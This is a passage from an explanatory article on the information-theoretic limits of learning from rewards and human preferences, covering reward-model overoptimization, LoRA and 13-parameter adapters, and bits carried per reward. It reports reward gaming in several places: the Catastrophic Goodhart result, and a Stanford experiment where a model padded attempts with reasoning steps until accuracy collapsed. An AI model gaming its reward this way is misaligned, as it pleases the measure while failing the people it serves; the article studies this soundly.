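The experiment tests the shape of the curve but gives little evidence about its height, because both a and b were fitted to the data. The highest gold reward is also hard to reach in practice. Aouad and colleagues could find the best n because they had the judge's score for every answer, but a company with only a proxy would have to guess when to stop.

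They got similar results when they replaced best-of-n selection with exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/λ). A smaller λ gives a stronger tilt. This is the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per nat of KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proved that the reward gain from tilting is exactly λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For bell-curve rewards, this gain equals σ√(2K), so a learner who knows the rewards can reach the first half of the ceiling.

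Reinforcement learning may fall well short of this ideal. In tests on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n selection came close to the limit at every KL divergence, while two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed far below it. Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model, so they did not test whether the formula describes the gains from training one.

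### Transfer between prompts

The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so a label gives no information about answers outside its pair. Taken literally, the theory allows no gain on the experiment's test prompts, which were all new and had no answers in the labeled pairs. For a training prompt, it allows the same 3.6σ at every dataset size, because Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts and kept the number of labeled answers per prompt at 600.

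The gold reward on the test prompts still grew with M. The proxies must have learned features that good answers to different prompts share, such as correct code or clear explanations. Aouad and colleagues use p to represent this kind of transfer, and call it a stylized measure that is not central to their analysis. But p only measures how often the same answer suits several prompts. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, although the ceiling depends heavily on it.

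A reward model can apply what it learns to far more questions than those that share an answer with its training data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, using visitors' votes as labels. A model trained only on the mathematics forum scored 83.3 on RewardBench, close to the 84.4 scored by a model trained on all the forums, although few of the test questions could have shared an answer with the training data.

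Transfer could remove the data limit. If an answer's reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, enough comparisons reveal all the weights, and the learner can then score answers that nobody has labeled. At that point, only K would limit the gain. The slow growth in the experiment suggests that the proxies were not close to that point, at least up to 300,000 comparisons.

A related theory has the same weakness: it assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how many bits a proxy must contain about the true reward before a very capable system can safely maximize it. The number is inversely proportional to the chance that the system can bring about any particular outcome. If that chance is one in a million, the required average reward is 0.5, and maximizing an arbitrary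 objective would yield about 0.01, their formula gives at least 2.3 million bits, nearly eight times what 300,000 comparisons can carry. They also consider groups of similar outcomes with identical rewards and argue that the requirement could remain enormous, but they still assume that learning about one group reveals nothing about another.

### Other rewards and human judges

The assumption that rewards follow a bell curve matters as much as the assumption of independence. If rewards followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the best of 600,000 answers would be 12.9 standard deviations above the average rather than 4.8. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the √K limit holds for any rewards whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. The gold rewards that Aouad and colleagues examined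 for four prompts were all skewed the other way, with the longer tail among bad answers, so very good answers may be even rarer than the theory assumes.

Heavy tails in the proxy's errors are more dangerous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a model can then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, by occasionally giving an answer whose proxy reward is far too high. The model's true quality need not improve at all, so a limit on K would not prevent this. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, though this is only indirect evidence about the errors.

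The theory of Aouad and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected true reward given the labels. Optimizing this proxy harder never lowers the average true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed therefore comes from flaws in trained reward models that the ceiling does not account for.

Finally, a simulated judge is easier to imitate than people are, because it applies one standard to every answer and another neural network can learn that standard from its labels. Gao and colleagues warned that their setup doesn't account for any gap between what labelers choose and what they want, and neither does the newer experiment.

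There is some evidence that more data helps less with predicting human taste. Wang, Lin and colleagues later trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from StackExchange. With more data, the models improved steadily on tests with planted errors, and the larger models also improved on questions with right answers. More data did not consistently improve results on tests of subjective preference. The researchers attribute this partly to style, because their models became more neutral about length and formatting while some of the tests rewarded longer answers.

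## How much information reinforcement learning puts into a model's weights

The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived limits how good a model's answers can become, whatever method improves them. Companies usually improve them with reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with high rewards more likely. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what a model writes, and a large model has billions of them. Researchers have tried to work out how many bits the rewards add to the weights, mostly for tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers.

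### One bit per attempt

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares full training, which can change every weight, with a cheaper method that changes very few. A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, scaled by a constant γ:

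W′ = W + γBA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Each additional rank adds a column to B and a row to A.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct final answers. Training only a rank-1 adapter, which has about 3 million trainable numbers, gave the same accuracy as training all the weights, within the noise of such experiments.

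Thinking Machines Lab had expected this result. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce example text, and each token (a word or part of a word) provides about 1 bit. In reinforcement learning, an attempt can run to thousands of tokens but receives only one reward. One test used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided 320,000 bits at one bit per reward. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter had room for about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times what the rewards could provide. Supervised training on 320,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each could provide 320 million bits, far more than the adapter could hold. In the lab's supervised experiments, small adapters did fall behind, at a point that depended on their rank.

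It may seem odd that an update to millions of numbers can carry only one bit. In the basic form of the method, each update is a product:

update = advantage × direction

The direction is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more likely. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for the same problem. The training program can calculate the direction from the attempt alone, so only the advantage depends on what the reward measures. By the data processing inequality, the update carries no more information about the reward rule than the advantage does, which is at most the advantage's entropy. This limit applies to this family of methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict the consequences of its actions could get more information from each attempt.

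### Pass rates, groups and graded rewards

A pass/fail reward carries a full bit only if the model passes half the time. If the model passes with probability p, the reward carries at most h(p) bits, by the same formula as for a noisy comparison. If there is only one right answer, the model would gain −log₂(p) bits from seeing it instead, as shown in the last column of the table.

| Pass rate | Bits from the reward, at most | Bits from seeing the right answer |
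|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |

A rare success carries a lot of information, but the average attempt carries little. If the model passes once in 1,000 attempts, the pass carries 10 bits and each failure carries almost nothing, so the average is 0.011 bits per attempt. Training can also discard the little information that failures carry. If all 32 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights stay the same. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens with 72% of problems.

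Attempts at the same problem also provide overlapping information, as the pairs in an InstructGPT ranking do. Suppose the reward checks only the final answer and each problem has one right answer. Even if 32 attempts give 32 different answers, either one of them is right or none is, which makes 33 possible results. The 32 rewards together therefore carry at most log₂(33) = 5.04 bits, rather than 32. By this count, the 320,000 attempts provided at most about 50,000 bits about the right answers.

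A reward with more levels can carry more information, up to log₂(B) bits for B levels, and a program can also reward each step or each token. If storage limited small adapters, rewards that carry more information should require larger adapters. Gernitis tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters in a Stanford student report, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density* (2026). One reward checked the final answer, another scored each reasoning step, and a third compared every token with the preferences of a larger model. With all three rewards, rank-1 adapters did about as well as full training, and Gernitis concluded that the information in the reward does not determine how large an adapter must be.

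The test was too small to settle this. Each run used 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, so even one bit per token would give at most 2.5 million bits. The smallest adapter, at rank 1, has roughly a million parameters for this model and can store about 2 million bits, so even the densest reward could barely have filled it.

### Thirteen parameters

A stricter test makes the adapter so small that it cannot hold what the rewards provide. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did this with a method they call TinyLoRA:

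W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix and represent its strongest patterns. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many matrices in the model can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. They also trained adapters of the same sizes on worked solutions.

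| Trainable parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The rest of the adapter does not depend on the rewards, so the trained weights contain at most 208 bits of information about the rewards, although training used 90,000 attempts. This limit is much tighter than the one from counting rewards, and it requires no assumption about how much information each attempt provides.

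How much the model improved is less clear. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure taken from earlier work, and 91.8% after training with 13 parameters. Some of the larger gain may therefore reflect how the model presents its answers. But small adapters also helped on harder problems. Across six mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% after full training.

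Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Their experiments cover only mathematics that the models could already partly do, so they do not show how much information a model needs to learn something harder.

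### Bits per token of computation

Rewards look even less informative per unit of computation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that for most of pretraining a model can gain about 3 bits from each token. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem took more than 10,000 tokens in 2025, so a pass/fail reward provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. Attempts at long software tasks could take a million tokens, in which case pretraining can provide about 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

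The estimate of 3 bits per token may be more than a model retains. The essay checks it against GPT-4, assuming about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. The memory that stores the parameters comes to about 3 bits per token. But at the 2 usable bits per parameter that Thinking Machines Lab cites, the model could retain only about 0.2 bits per token. Pretraining would still provide 200,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning with million-token attempts.

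Both figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay. Some bits are also more useful than others, according to the essay. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth very little. The best guess in the essay is that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but will improve other abilities less than pretraining did.

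*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, addresses why reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. Its explanation is that pretraining provides many bits about predicting text, most of them irrelevant to any given task, while every bit of reward concerns the task. Improvement is this fast only if the model is already close to succeeding. Older programs that learned Atari games from scratch needed millions of hours of play because they had to learn everything from rewards.

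Models usually improve less when they learn to imitate their own successful attempts than when they are trained with reinforcement learning, even though imitation draws on every token. The post cites this as evidence that the extra bits drown out the useful ones. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts passed. Imitation therefore gets no more information about the task than reinforcement learning does, and it gets less if it ignores the failures. The comparison shows only that the two methods use the same rewards differently.

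### How a few bits change every answer

Morris and colleagues describe how rewards distinguish features that help the model succeed from irrelevant ones. Helpful features occur more often in attempts with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many attempts. A worked solution comes with no rewards to make this distinction, so a model that learns to copy it has to treat the steps that matter and the author's habits of phrasing alike.

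Suppose a model shows its working in one attempt out of eight, and passes 80% of the time when it does and 50% when it doesn't. After 400 attempts, it will have passed about 40 of the 50 with working and 175 of the 350 without. The difference in pass rates is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the model also starts some attempts with "Sure", those attempts will pass about as often as the rest, so training won't consistently push the model toward or away from the habit.

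If training makes the model show its working every time, its pass rate rises from 54% to 80%. The 400 rewards carried at most 400 bits, but each new answer adds a KL divergence of log₂(8) = 3 bits from the original model's behaviour, or 3 million bits over a million answers. The total keeps growing because the model learns once that showing its working helps, then does it on every problem. It could already show its working, so it did not have to learn how from the rewards.

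The same seems to hold outside mathematics. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for short programs that adapt a language model to mathematics, translation and following instructions. A program can contain a prompt, a small adapter or compressed training examples, and its length is an upper limit on the information the model was missing. Programs of 151 kilobytes or less were enough for strong performance on some tasks, and often a few kilobytes were enough. That is about as much information as the labels in HH-RLHF or SHP carry after discounting for noise.

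After pretraining alone, models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance. Later training shortened these programs by several orders of magnitude, so it seems to have made existing abilities much easier to access. The program lengths do not include the work of finding each program, which can take far more data than the program contains.

### From labels to weights

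When a program checks a mathematics answer, it can provide new information about which answers are right. Human preference labels usually cover a fixed set of answers, and a reward model then scores millions of new attempts that no person reads.

Suppose a company collects 100,000 comparisons and trains its model on 5.3 million attempts, about as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1-Zero. If the reward model gives each attempt a 16-bit score, the scores contain up to 85 million bits. But they depend only on the reward model and the attempts. By the data processing inequality, and assuming that the prompts reveal nothing about the labelers,

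I(preferences; trained model) ≤ I(preferences; original model) + I(preferences; labels | original model)

The first term on the right is what the model learned about such people in pretraining, which could be a great deal. The second is what the labels add, at most 100,000 bits here. Scoring ten times as many attempts changes neither term and can only move more of the reward model's information into the language model.

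Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, training a language model directly on the labels leads to the same model as training a reward model first and then using it to train the language model. The conditions include perfect optimization, and a reward model and language model that can represent the same set of preferences.

In practice, the longer route, through a reward model, did better. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and used direct preference optimization for both routes so that the training method could not explain the difference. In the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to those from training directly on the human labels. The longer route also improved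 a model already trained on those labels, without any new human judgments.

Swamy and colleagues considered whether the extra summaries were valuable in themselves, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. They think the better explanation is that recognizing a good summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the labels, and reinforcement learning then searches for a model that follows it. Much smaller reward models selected summaries about as well as large ones, which supports this explanation. The labels contain the same information whether a model is trained on them directly or through a reward model, but using a reward model and reinforcement learning seems to make more of it usable, much as Turgeman and Tirer's projection helped their program learn from few examples.

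### Applying this to human judgments

The limit on each update applies to any reward, including a reward model's score. Small adapters should also suffice for many preference datasets, since the labels often contain fewer bits than a rank-1 adapter can store. The evidence on instruction following supports this, although the 13-parameter result comes only from mathematics.

The claim that every bit of reward is relevant holds less well for reward models trained on labelers' judgments. The 2026 blog post assumes a reward that measures exactly what people want. A reward model also learns labelers' habits, such as a preference for long answers, and reinforcement learning can select for those just as efficiently. If 208 bits can make a model much better at mathematics, a few hundred bits about a flaw in the reward might make it much worse.

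In the Stanford experiment, this happened with the reward for reasoning steps. A separate model judged how plausible each step looked, without knowing the right answer. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to a peak of about 48%, then fell to zero as the trained model filled its attempts with more and more steps and stopped giving answers. Gernitis traces the collapse to the way training added up the scores, which rewarded extra steps and made the updates too large. The reward based on final answers raised accuracy to more than 50% without a collapse.

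A company with a reliable checker can keep collecting new information from more attempts as long as the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If users rate new answers as the model writes them, their ratings can also keep adding information about what they want. If the company uses a fixed reward model instead, it eventually has to collect more judgments from people.

### Preference information inside trained models

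The inequality limits what the labels can add, but it does not show how much information about preferences a finished model contains. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) developed a way to compare models by how much of this information they contain. They had language models read preferred and rejected answers from 10,000 samples of the Tulu preference data.

As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The researchers measured how close each arrow points to 100 random directions, then calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. They did this for all the answers together and for the preferred and rejected answers separately:

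preference information = H(arrows) − H(arrows | preferred or rejected)

The result is zero if the two kinds of answer produce the same spread of arrows, and it rises as the model represents the two kinds more differently.

Across 47 models, this figure had a rank correlation of 0.76 with average scores on six benchmarks and 0.39 with scores on a test of following precise instructions. Llama models and Google's Gemma 3 contained more preference information after post-training, which includes learning from preferences, than before it. Earlier Gemma models showed no significant pattern.

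These figures cannot be compared with the number of bits in a preference dataset. Conklin and colleagues divide the entropies by their maximum, so the results run from 0 to 1, and they intend the results only for comparing models on the same data. The preferred answers in Tulu are also often more relevant or more correct than the rejected ones. A model that is good at mathematics may represent right and wrong answers differently without having learned anything from labelers, which could explain much of the correlation with benchmark scores.

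The increase after post-training is better evidence that training on preferences adds preference information, but post-training usually also includes supervised examples. To isolate what the labels contributed, one could train two copies of the same model, one on the real labels and one on randomly swapped ones, and compare their preference information.
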